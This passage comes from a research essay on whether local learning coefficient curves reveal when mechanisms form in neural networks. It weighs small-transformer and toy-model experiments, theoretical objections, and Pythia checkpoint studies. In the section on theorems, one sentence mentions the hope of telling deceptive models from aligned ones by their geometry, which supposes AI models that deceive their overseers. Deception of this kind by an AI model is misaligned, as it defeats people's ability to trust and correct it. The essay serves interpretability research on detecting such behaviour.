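Two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are also clear in the loss curve. The later two came from the LLC curve. But the LLC curve has no boundary at some changes that the team found by other means. Around step 23,000, for instance, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in each input to refine its answer, while it kept improving on the early ones. This happened in the middle of a stage, while the LLC estimate was still rising.

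This experiment also suggests that LLC estimates don't just measure curvature. The team tracked the trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These measures missed three of the four boundaries, and from about step 20,000 they fell while the LLC estimate kept rising. The quadratic formula suggests why they can move differently. One direction can add at most ½ to the LLC estimate but any amount to the trace, so a few sharply curved directions can dominate the trace without dominating the estimate.

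### Curves for individual attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) plotted a refined LLC curve for each of the 16 heads in the same run of the language model. To identify what each head did independently of the LLC, they replaced the head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program sorted these tokens by pattern, such as a closing bracket or the continuation of a repeated sequence, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. They identified two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and one head that attends to the current token but whose role they do not fully understand. They called the other eleven "multigram heads" because they mostly help predict common combinations of tokens.

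The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, grouped the heads largely by role. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye because the usual criteria worked poorly with only eight curves per layer, so they had some freedom to choose a grouping that fitted. Three more training runs provided a better test. Groups fitted to the first run sorted most heads in the new runs correctly, but in one run a previous-token head landed in the wrong group, and in another the current-token head did not stand out from the rest.

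The whole-model curve was less consistent. In some of these runs it never dipped between the second and fourth stages, although Hoogland and colleagues had found the dip in all five of theirs. The curves for the multigram heads still turned downward at about that point in every run. The dip also depends on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-model measurement on other kinds of text and raised nβ from 23 to 30. The dip flattened out on many of these datasets and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on the others. They thought the higher nβ was a more likely cause than the text.

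Among the multigram heads, those that had memorised more token combinations tended to have higher refined LLCs. Heads with simple jobs, such as matching brackets or continuing repeated sequences, had lower values. This is some of the best small-model evidence for claim 2, that the estimate tracks complexity, but the count of memorised combinations covers only eleven heads in one run.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one was clearly higher on computer code. The researchers predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing the head hurt the model's predictions most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The curves for code also suggested that the two heads had formed several thousand steps apart, which the researchers confirmed by ablating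 each in turn and measuring what the other could do. The whole-model curve had shown both events as one stage.

In another case, the curves led researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. They measured each head's refined LLC on predictions simple enough for a one-layer model to make. After about step 6,500, the values fell in the first-layer multigram heads, even though those heads still seemed to predict token combinations. The researchers suspected that the heads were switching from making simple predictions themselves to supplying information to second-layer heads. To test this, they cut the connection from these heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, beginning at about the time the researchers had expected from the curves, but had little effect on non-nested brackets by the end of training.

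Of the small-model studies, this one comes closest to how people hope to use LLC curves in large models. An unexplained change in geometry suggested a mechanism, and an intervention that did not involve the LLC supported that explanation. But it helped a great deal that the model has only 16 heads, that the researchers had already classified all of them, and that they knew roughly when the model began to behave differently from a one-layer model.

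They also compared the refined LLC with ablation, which generally takes less computation, and with the Hessian trace, which takes about as much as the refined LLC. Ablation scores, tracked over training, identified many of the same heads. One version of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the refined LLC did. The Hessian trace gave a similar ranking but noisier curves. Ablation was better at revealing the unusual early behaviour of one multigram head, while the refined LLC was better at distinguishing one of the induction heads. The refined LLC is therefore a useful addition to ablation for working out what individual heads do, but these results don't show that it could replace ablation.

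### Transformers that sort lists

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. Its dimensions imply about 50,000 parameters. The model's mechanism can be read unusually directly from its weights. Multiplying a head's weight matrices together gives one table showing which numbers the head attends to and another showing how an attended number changes the output. In the trained model, the heads attend to the smallest number larger than the one the model has just written, and copy it.

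In the first hundred or so steps, the loss fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Next, the heads divided the numbers between them, and the estimate fell. Looking only for rises in the curve would therefore have missed this new, more orderly mechanism.

When the training lists contained numbers that were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, the estimate fell further. Near the estimate's lowest point, one head switched to suppressing the numbers that the other head copied, which the researchers call "copy suppression". This did not change the model's accuracy but made it slightly more confident. The researchers used different sampler settings for the two models, including a weaker pull γ for the one with closer numbers. By the quadratic formula, a weaker pull raises the estimate, so the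 difference in γ cannot explain why the second model ended with a lower one.

One variant gives some evidence that the LLC responds specifically to useful structure. Removing layer normalisation made the model learn more slowly. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, then simplified the model's matrices when accuracy was still only 20%. The total rank of those matrices, a cruder measure of complexity, fell at that point, but the LLC estimate fell only later, when the heads divided up the numbers.

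Two other variants count against a close match between curve and mechanism. A single-head model has no other head to divide the numbers with, yet its LLC estimate also fell by a small amount late in training. In a three-head model, the third head switched to copy suppression around step 5,900. The change was clear in the weight tables and in the loss on lists with closer numbers, but the LLC curve showed no sign of it. This case is enough to refute claim 4, that a quiet curve means nothing formed, as a general rule.

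The researchers trained the basic model with three seeds. The number of ranges the heads divided the numbers into varied by at most one, and the other results held. They did not systematically repeat the variants with different seeds, so the miss in the three-head model may come from a single run.

### Toy models of superposition

A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The standard toy model compresses a list of features, most of which are usually zero, into a few numbers, often just two, and is trained to reconstruct the list. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the model's loss. They found that with two hidden dimensions, the arrangements where training can settle include regular polygons with a feature at each corner. Plotting a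 network's weights therefore shows which arrangement it has reached.

Both Bayesian inference and ordinary training moved rapidly from one arrangement to another, and the LLC estimate changed suddenly when they did. Hoogland and colleagues cite this result as one reason to read changes in the LLC as qualitative changes in a model. The result supports that reading because Chen and colleagues could calculate the arrangements in advance and did not need the curve to find them. But it concerns runs in which a transition occurs, so it doesn't show how often training produces a clean transition or what the curve does when there isn't one.

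An informal report posted on a forum in 2026 addressed both questions. Its author trained the toy model with 20 seeds in one configuration and looked for a sudden increase in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the weights use the available dimensions. Only about a quarter of the runs showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump, and roughly one in five became permanently stuck in a worse solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

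The same study then varied the sparsity of the features. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and dropped the rest, so no transition occurred. LLC drift (the change in the estimate over training) should have been small there if it tracked the formation of mechanisms, but it was about three times as large as at the usual sparsity of 0.7. Using the curve to date the features would also have placed them far too late, because individual features emerged around step 700, while the measurable change in the LLC accompanied the much later jump in rank.

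The report deserves some weight, though not a great deal. Its main strengths are that it used many seeds, compared the jumps with random points and included a condition with no transition. The author mentions a manuscript in preparation, but the post gives no sampler settings or error bars and doesn't define drift precisely. Five clean runs out of 20 are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

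The threefold difference in drift may come mostly from how often features appear in the data. If sparsity means the chance that a feature is absent, as it usually does in this model, each feature is present 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The loss depends on each weight more often at 0.3, so its curvature should be about 2.3 times as large. At settings where the LLC estimate is roughly proportional to curvature, that alone would explain most of the difference. Drift would still be a poor sign that a mechanism has formed, because the data could change its size without any transition. The comparison within runs would not be affected, because the data stay the same throughout each run.

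### Boundaries, quiet periods and the choice of tasks

Hoogland and colleagues partly guarded against circular reasoning by using a rule to set their stage boundaries. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the tolerance for a near-zero slope. After they made those choices, a program found the stages without further judgement.

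They then searched for changes that matched the stages, which left them free to decide what counted as a match. Long stages make matches easier to find because a network in training is nearly always changing in some way, and one stage in the regression model lasted 194,000 steps. The study doesn't include a comparison with randomly placed boundaries, which would show how much of the agreement is due to chance. This objection applies less to the induction circuit, for which the measurements already existed, than to the learning of common token sequences.

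Urdshals and Urdshals set the boundaries between stages by looking at the curves and the weight tables together. They note that if they had used only the peaks and troughs of their measures, they would not have marked the period of overlapping heads as a separate stage. Their results show that geometry and mechanism often change together in a list-sorting model, but not how accurately someone could have located the changes from the LLC curve alone.

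Researchers studied quiet periods much less than transitions. To measure false alarms, they need stretches of training in which they have good evidence, obtained without the LLC, that no mechanism formed. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in the language model's last stage, which covers two-thirds of training, but they warned that their measurements could have missed some. Wang and colleagues found at least one. The current-token head's connections to the second-layer multigram heads, which had strengthened dramatically late in the previous stage, weakened just as dramatically early in this one. Finding no changes is therefore not enough to show that a period was quiet. The clearest deliberate test of a case without a transition is the toy model at a sparsity of 0.3, which comes from the least formal of these sources.

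The tasks may also make the LLC look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues chose their two settings because earlier work had studied in-context learning in them as an example of a sudden change. They also suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the first plateau more prominent, because a smaller vocabulary makes each pair of tokens more common. Researchers have also reported LLC changes alongside grokking in modular arithmetic, another task known for a striking transition. These are sensible choices for a first test, since a measure that fails on sharp transitions is unlikely to succeed on gradual ones. But the LLC probably detects a larger share of transitions in such tasks than it would where mechanisms form gradually or several at a time. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

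### What an alarm is worth when formations are rare

False alarms matter more when the event of interest is rare. Suppose someone divides training into 1,000 windows and treats a bend in the LLC curve as a sign that a mechanism is forming. A bend appears in 90% of the windows in which a mechanism forms and in 20% of the others. These percentages and the two scenarios in the table are invented.

| Invented example | Half of windows contain a formation | One in twenty contains a formation |
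|---|---|---|
| Windows with a formation | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| Quiet windows | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 19% |

The detector is equally good in both scenarios. Most of its alarms are false in the second only because there are many more windows in which no mechanism forms, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. The small-model experiments resemble the first scenario, since the researchers chose short training runs in which they expected several mechanisms to form.

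Which scenario fits a large language model depends on the question. Some mechanism is probably forming in almost every window, so an alarm that meant only "something is forming" would usually be correct but of little use. A developer worried about one particular ability, however, is looking for an event that may happen only once in a run. An alarm could still help that developer choose where to run further tests, because it raises the estimated probability of a formation from 5% to 19%. Most alarms would still be false, so an alarm alone should not be treated as a discovery.

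In the second scenario, the detector gives no signal in 765 windows, five of which contain a formation. A quiet curve therefore lowers the chance of a formation from 5% to about 0.7%. This assumes that the detector catches 90% of formations. If it caught only half, as it might when formations are gradual, a quiet curve would lower the chance only to about 3%.

None of the small-model studies measures either rate. A good experiment would fix the alarm rule in advance and test it on many windows that researchers had labelled without using the LLC. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, it would need at least 59 independent quiet windows with no alarms. Windows from the same run are not fully independent, so the experiment would need many runs. Training that many small models is practical. Hoogland and colleagues needed only about 1.5 hours of computing on Google's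 AI chips to train each extra copy of their language model, although labelling the windows would take much longer.

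## Theoretical arguments for and against transfer to large models

Someone who uses small-model experiments to read a large model's LLC curve is relying on an argument like this:

1. In small networks, the LLC curve changes when a mechanism forms.
2. Large models resemble small ones in whatever makes the curve follow the mechanism.
3. So when a large model's curve changes, a mechanism is probably forming.

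The small-model experiments support the first premise, with some exceptions, but they cannot support the second because they did not involve large models. The conclusion also requires a low false-alarm rate, which these experiments did not measure.

The second premise can hold even if large and small models differ in some ways. Reiss (2017), writing about economics, argues that a difference between two systems matters only if it concerns the features responsible for the causal relation. For example, when someone uses a poison's effect on one species to predict its effect on another, differences in digestion matter but differences in fur colour normally don't.

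Large models form more mechanisms at once than small ones, and this difference probably matters for LLC curves. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who helped bring singular learning theory to AI safety, gave an example in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). While one structure is forming in a large model, he said, another part may be memorising the names of US presidents, so the loss keeps falling and never reaches a plateau.

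Suppose mechanisms start forming at random moments, an average of k are forming at any time, and each adds the same amount to the LLC curve's slope. The slope then fluctuates by about 1/√k of its average. If k is 1, the fluctuations are as large as the average and separate stages stand out. If k is 10,000, the fluctuations are only 1% of the average, and one extra mechanism changes the slope by 0.01%.

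Murfet expects transitions that affect the whole model to be rare and proposes using refined LLCs to look for local ones. He also told Filan that, in preliminary results, the stages looked broadly similar in GPT-2 Small, which is about 50 times the size of the small language model with five stages. But he said it remained unclear whether the theory's picture of transitions was relevant to very large models.

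### What the theorems establish

The main theoretical reason to expect transfer is that Watanabe's theorems hold for any fixed number of parameters. They were designed for models with degeneracy, which neural networks have at every size. Murfet has argued in an online discussion that experiments confirming a fundamental theory support far more conclusions than the same experiments would on their own. On this view, the small-transformer studies mainly test the theory, and if it holds up, researchers can trust its consequences in models they have not tested.

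Murfet's best example is a prediction he says he made in mid-2023. He used the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, to predict stages of training in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. If two solutions have the same loss, the formula favours the one with the lower LLC once n is large enough. Hoogland and colleagues later found one such stage in their language model and two in their regression model. This is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, but the formula does not determine whether or when such a stage will occur in a given run.

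Murfet's argument works only for conclusions that follow from the theory. Inferring a mechanism in a language model from the theorems takes several steps, and these steps have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| With enough data, a region's LLC helps determine its posterior probability | Watanabe's theorems |
| The posterior jumps between regions as data accumulate | Expected from the theorems if the terms they leave out do not interfere; seen in toy models |
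| Gradient descent makes similar jumps | No general theorem; seen in toy models |
| The LLC estimate follows changes in the true LLC | Checked in deep linear networks |
| A change in the LLC reflects a change in mechanism | No general theorem; examples in small networks |

People who read curves need the last step most, but a small example shows why no theorem could guarantee it in general. Suppose a model predicts y as ax₁ + bx₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are always equal in the training data. The model then fits the data perfectly whenever a + b = 1. The loss is proportional to (a + b − 1)², so the LLC is 1/2 at all of these settings, as with (u + v)². At one of them the model uses only x₁, and at another it uses only x₂. Training could move the model from the first setting to the second, completely changing which input it relies on, while the loss and the LLC stayed the same.

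The two versions would behave differently on new data where x₁ and x₂ no longer matched. This is a problem for Hoogland's hope of telling deceptive models from aligned ones by their geometry. Real networks may rarely have such perfectly matched alternatives, but researchers have to establish this by experiment.

Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), raised a similar problem about simplicity. Some introductions to the theory had suggested that low-LLC solutions are simple functions, and that this helps explain why trained networks do well on new data. Skalse objected that a model's preference for simple functions depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions, and that the theory abstracts away from both.

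The one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − b³)x² illustrates the objection. At b = 0 it computes x², and if the true function is x², the loss nearby rises as b⁶, so the LLC is 1/6. At b = 1 it computes zero for every input, and if the true function is zero, the loss nearby rises as (b − 1)², so the LLC is 1/2. The constant zero function is therefore more complex than x² when complexity is measured by the LLC. Skalse's own example was a polynomial with 15 parameters. Murfet was unsure which of its solutions had the lower LLC (the volume law appears to give a tie), but he agreed that models of the kind Skalse wanted exist.

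Murfet replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, not the length of the shortest program for a function. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can do well on new data, but agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so. He said its value for now is in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse also expects it to be useful there, and thinks low LLCs are almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks.

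The two largely agree, but Skalse's point weakens the case for transfer. Watanabe's theorems assume very little about a model's internal structure, which is why they apply to both (1 − b³)x² and a billion-parameter transformer. Whatever connects the LLC to circuits must therefore come from facts about transformers, training and text, and those facts could change with scale.

### Finite data and approximate degeneracy

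The theorems describe the limit of infinite data with a fixed number of parameters. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that real networks are nowhere near this limit. He accepts the mathematics but calls it "true but boring" for realistic models.

One of his concerns is the number of parameters. The free energy formula omits terms that grow more slowly than log n, and these can be large when there are many parameters. In the earlier example, a solution with a loss lower by 0.01 but an LLC higher by 15 took over at about 14,000 data points. Now suppose the network has a billion parameters and the omitted terms penalise that solution by 0.001 per parameter. The penalty totals a million, which moves the crossover to about 100 million data points. The difference in LLC then contributes only about 276 to the comparison, so it has almost no effect on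 when the switch happens. This penalty is invented, but Murfet told Filan that the omitted terms were large enough to matter even in the toy model of superposition.

Vaintrob's other concern is that the theorems require exact degeneracy. The loss u⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. Adding the tiny term 0.0001u² raises the LLC to 1/2, because u² exceeds u⁴ near zero. But the added term dominates only where the loss is below about a hundred-millionth, so a Bayesian learner would need about 100 million data points to detect it. At any coarser scale, the loss behaves as if its LLC were still 1/4. Vaintrob expects real networks to be full of such near-degeneracies, since a trained network usually only approximates the ideal solution. Apart from the effect of a few exact symmetries, their true LLCs would then be the values given by classical statistics.

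The first of Vaintrob's two examples is a network that learns modular addition with squared-error loss. An existing analysis of this network treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a fixed distribution. Vaintrob reports that the analysis correctly predicts the results of Bayesian sampling, and that the quantity corresponding to the LLC comes from the whole distribution of neurons rather than from a basin around any one degenerate solution.

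The second example is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two narrower ones, as in LoRA, a common method for adapting language models efficiently. The theory gives a simple answer if the matrix acts strongly in some directions and not at all in the rest. According to Vaintrob, the strengths in real weight matrices mostly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 1,000th strength is about 6% of the first, and the 1,001st is only 0.04% smaller than the 1,000th, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the strengths as zero. Vaintrob says that imposing one anyway gives badly wrong predictions, though he leaves out much of the derivation.

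Chen and Murfet's account of temperature partly answers this objection. LLC estimates come from sampling at a finite scale, so they can reflect a near-degeneracy that would disappear in the infinite-data limit. In the u⁴ example, a coarse estimate near 1/4 is arguably more useful than the true value of 1/2, because it describes the valley at the scale that matters for predictions.

Vaintrob would probably agree. He praises several of the experiments and thinks the estimates measure something real, which he would describe in thermodynamic terms. His objection therefore does little to undermine the experiments. It weakens Murfet's argument from theory more, because if the small-model results don't depend on the limit in Watanabe's theorems, they don't confirm that the theorems describe networks of practical size.

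### Gradient descent, text and reinforcement learning

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Skalse does not think this is a serious problem, because he considers the two similar in practice. But Murfet told Filan that no rigorous theory justifies applying results about Bayesian learning to gradient descent, and that he did not expect a solution soon.

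His better reply is that the LLC describes how a checkpoint's loss changes when someone perturbs its weights, regardless of how training reached that checkpoint. Researchers can therefore measure the LLC without assuming anything about Bayesian learning, but they need such assumptions to use the theory to predict which solution training will find or when a transition is due. The objection is thus much more serious for early warning of a capability than for describing a finished run.

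The theorems also assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Neighbouring words are not independent, but researchers can mostly avoid the problem by treating each passage as a single data point. For Hoogland and colleagues' language model, counting passages of 1,000 tokens instead of single tokens lowers log n from about 22 to 15 and leaves the form of the theory unchanged. Skalse notes that theorists can also relax the assumption to some extent.

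LLC curves are harder to interpret when the training distribution changes. If a developer adds more computer code halfway through training, the loss surface changes even before the parameters do, so an LLC computed on the current mixture can jump even if the model has developed no new mechanism. Using the same data to measure every checkpoint prevents this. But a checkpoint trained on one mixture may be far from a minimum of the loss on another, where the estimator is less reliable.

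Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The training data then come partly from the model and change whenever its parameters do. Watanabe's theorems are about fitting data from a fixed source, so they do not cover this process as they stand. The volume law needs only a quantity with a minimum, so one could define a similar coefficient using the gap between the model's expected reward and the best achievable reward. But the small-model studies of circuits used only prediction tasks, so they give no evidence about whether such a coefficient would reflect the model's mechanisms.

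### The extrapolator's circle

The hardest sceptical argument to answer is that researchers would need to know when mechanisms form in large models to show that these models resemble small ones in the right way. They would have to compare those times with the learning-coefficient curves, but if they already knew the times, they would not need the curves. This argument would apply even to a method with no known theoretical flaws.

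Philosophers of science know this problem from research on animals. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1995) argues that an experiment on animals can test a claim about people only if there are no causally relevant differences between animals and people. It also argues that researchers can confirm this only by testing people, which the animal experiments were supposed to make unnecessary. Daniel Steel named the problem the "extrapolator's circle" in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

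LaFollette and Shanks give several examples of species that perform similar functions through different mechanisms. Humans and pigs both break down phenol, a toxic chemical, and excrete it, but humans process 80% of it by attaching sulphate, while pigs rely almost entirely on a different reaction. Even rats and mice, which are closely related, give the same result for only about 70% of the substances tested for causing cancer. By analogy, two transformers that share an architecture and a training objective may still develop differently.

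LaFollette and Shanks's discussion of cancer tests is an even closer parallel to LLC curves. A defender of animal testing pointed out that all of the roughly 30 chemicals known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats. LaFollette and Shanks replied that in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to humans. A long list of known mechanisms that coincide with bends in the LLC curve could be equally misleading if the curve also bends for many other reasons.

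LaFollette and Shanks think that animal experiments are a good source of hypotheses about humans, which researchers must then test in other ways. LLC curves can likewise suggest hypotheses about large models, much as refined LLCs led Wang and colleagues to the bracket-matching circuit. Researchers who use a curve this way don't need to assume that large models resemble small ones, because their evidence comes from a later intervention, such as cutting a connection.

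Sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool, had early success on toy data and then a mixed record in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent another network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge built artificial data from known features, and the method recovered them. In language models, it found many features that people could interpret. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. But nobody had a list of the true features to check against. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from transformers with random weights scored about as high on a standard automated measure of interpretability as features from trained ones. The same year, researchers at Google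 DeepMind found that a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The toy tests could not have revealed these problems, because the artificial data consisted of sparse features by design.

### Two ways out of the circle

Steel's solution is to compare the model and the target only at selected stages of a process. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's main example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice, and scientists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. They could not ethically give people the poison, but they could compare how each species processes it. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, but rats and humans do not. The poison also damaged DNA in human cells much as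 it did in rats. Scientists could therefore choose the rat as the better model without tracing the whole process in humans.

Steel recommends looking for a late stage through which any effect must pass. If that stage responds the same way in both systems, differences at earlier stages have not blocked the effect. For LLC curves, a good candidate is the loss surface in the directions of a circuit's own parameters. Researchers who know only one circuit in a large model can check whether the refined LLC for its components changes as it forms, and then whether that change is visible in the whole-model curve.

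This method has an important limit, which Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* by distinguishing two tasks. The first is to find out whether a known association is causal. Scientists already knew that people exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, so it was unclear whether aflatoxin was a cause. The second task, which is harder, is to predict the effect of something that has never happened in the target. Suppose bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they will work in another where nobody has had one. The government can't tell from existing data on the second region whether people there will sleep under the nets or fish with them.

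Explaining a bend by a circuit that researchers have already found is like the aflatoxin case. Expecting the curve to reveal an unfamiliar dangerous ability is more like the bed-net case, because no checkpoint yet contains the ability, so researchers have nothing to compare. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for example by trying the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region. Researchers can likewise check how the sampler behaves in a large model without knowing any of the model's mechanisms, but this tests only whether the measurement works.

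The history of the thermometer suggests another approach. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how scientists measured temperatures beyond the range of their thermometers without using those thermometers to check the results. One of his requirements, overlap, is that a new method should agree with the old one over a range where both work. Scientists can then use the new method somewhat beyond that range and check the next method against it.

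The potter Josiah Wedgwood's temperature scale shows what can go wrong when the ranges of two instruments don't overlap enough. Mercury boils at about 356°C, far below the temperature of a kiln, so Wedgwood measured heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) recounts that he later tried to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, but his estimates were off. He could not compare the two instruments directly because his scale started at about 581°C, more than 200 degrees above mercury's boiling point. His conversion put the top of the scale at about 17,900°C, roughly three times as hot as the surface of the sun.

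To apply Chang's approach to LLC curves, researchers would work up through models of increasing size. At each size, they would use ablation and patching to establish when a few circuits form, then check whether the LLC curve detects them. Evidence that some circuits recur across model sizes makes this more practical, because researchers can follow the same circuit into larger models. If the curve detected the circuits at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, researchers could reasonably expect it to do so at 3 billion. They would have less reason to expect this in a model 100 times larger that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which might produce mechanisms absent from the smaller models.

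The choice of circuits could bias this comparison, as the choice of tasks may have done in small models, because circuits that researchers can work out by hand are likely to be compact. Researchers could guard against this by including circuits that form slowly or spread across many components, though establishing the ground truth for them would take much more work.

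## Open checkpoint suites: curves without mechanisms and mechanisms without curves

To compare LLC curves with known circuits in larger models, researchers need copies of those models from many points in training. Leading developers rarely release these, so most of the work uses Pythia, a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI trained for research on how models develop. Some researchers have plotted LLC curves for the Pythia models without looking for circuits, while others have traced circuits through the same models without measuring the LLC. Because both groups studied the same training runs, anyone can compare their results step by step.

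### The Pythia checkpoints

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's ten models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all of them on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Training lasts 143,000 steps, each using 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 143,000.

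The original suite has only one run per size, which makes it hard to tell a regular feature of training from an accident of the starting weights. *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal and colleagues, adds nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each of these 45 runs has its own random starting weights and its own ordering of the training text. Runs of the same size were very alike. Counting the five originals, only two of the 50 runs were outliers in final accuracy. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were also the runs in which the loss had suddenly spiked. Larger models have no public equivalent. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, but had not released the checkpoints when *PolyPythias* appeared.

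OLMo, a newer model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with training checkpoints. Some of these checkpoints were missing when Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) chose models for *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, so they used only Pythia. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) named OLMo 2 as another usable suite. Still, nearly everything known so far about circuits and LLC curves over a full training run at this scale comes from one model family, Pythia, trained on one collection of text.

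### LLC curves and compression

Urdshals and colleagues plotted whole-model LLC curves for nine Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They covered steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable there. In the six larger models, the estimate rises smoothly throughout, so the curves have no obvious boundaries to match with mechanisms. The curve for the small language model with five stages, by contrast, had plateaus and a dip.

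The three smallest models, with up to 70 million parameters, have less regular LLC curves. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy in small Pythia models falls between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, most of all in the smallest. They link this to "saturation", which occurs when a model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the output it has to produce. Saturation might also explain the irregular curves, but neither team compared the two.

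The curves were mainly meant to test whether models with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress. The team's main compression method was quantization, which rounds every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels. They reduced the number of levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, an increase that typically cuts the probability of the correct token by 39%. The critical number is the smallest number of levels that stays within this limit, and a model with a high critical number is hard to compress.

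The volume law suggests why the LLC should matter here. A grid with spacing h surrounds a solution with a cell of volume h^d, where d is the number of parameters. The cell should be no larger than the region where the loss rises by less than ε, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A solution with a higher LLC therefore needs a finer grid. The team presents this as an informal argument, separate from their theorem about encoding data.

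The measurements agreed with it in direction. The LLC estimate and the critical number of levels both rose during training, and over long stretches the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the fits leave out some checkpoints, shown as transparent points in the plots, and the team does not state a rule for choosing them. The R² values therefore describe only selected parts of each run. At step 90,000, the quantization method failed altogether for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters.

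Other ways of damaging the models gave more mixed results. A cruder form of quantization produced the same upward trend but poorer straight-line fits. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of narrower ones, models with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress, but in Pythia-6.9B the relationship levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding noise of the same absolute size to every weight did not give a clear one, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads produced curves too jagged to compare with the LLC.

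The formula also fails to predict the size of the effect. With ε at 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so a rise of 100 in the LLC of a billion-parameter model should raise the requirement by a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter. The experiment could not detect a change that small, since even going from 32 levels to 34 is a change of 0.09 bits. Either the estimates are far below the true LLCs, as the team suspects, or a tolerance of 0.5 is much too large for a law that describes the limit as ε goes to zero, or both.

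### Two quantities that rise together

The LLC and compressibility could be correlated just because both change over training, even if neither affects the other. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical number of levels against the training step and got curves that looked much like those for the LLC. They note that this is expected, since the LLC estimate rises with the step. The plots therefore cannot show whether the LLC predicts compressibility any better than the step number does.

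A high R² adds little here, because almost any two smoothly rising quantities will have one. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 and their square roots have an R² of 0.98, even though the relationship is curved. Leaving out the first two pairs raises it to 0.99.

The total curvature of the loss is another possible common cause, and a more direct one than training time. Both procedures disturb the weights and record how much the loss rises, so both results may depend on it. Rounding to levels a distance Δ apart shifts each weight by a more or less random amount with variance Δ²/12. If the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint and the curvatures for all the weights add up to T, the average rise in loss is TΔ²/24. To hold this at 0.5, Δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so for a fixed range of weights the number of levels grows in proportion to √T. At the Pythia settings, the LLC estimate is roughly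 proportional to T when most of the curvatures are small. The number of levels would then grow as the square root of the LLC estimate, and a square-root curve can easily pass for a straight line over a range such as 1 to 10.

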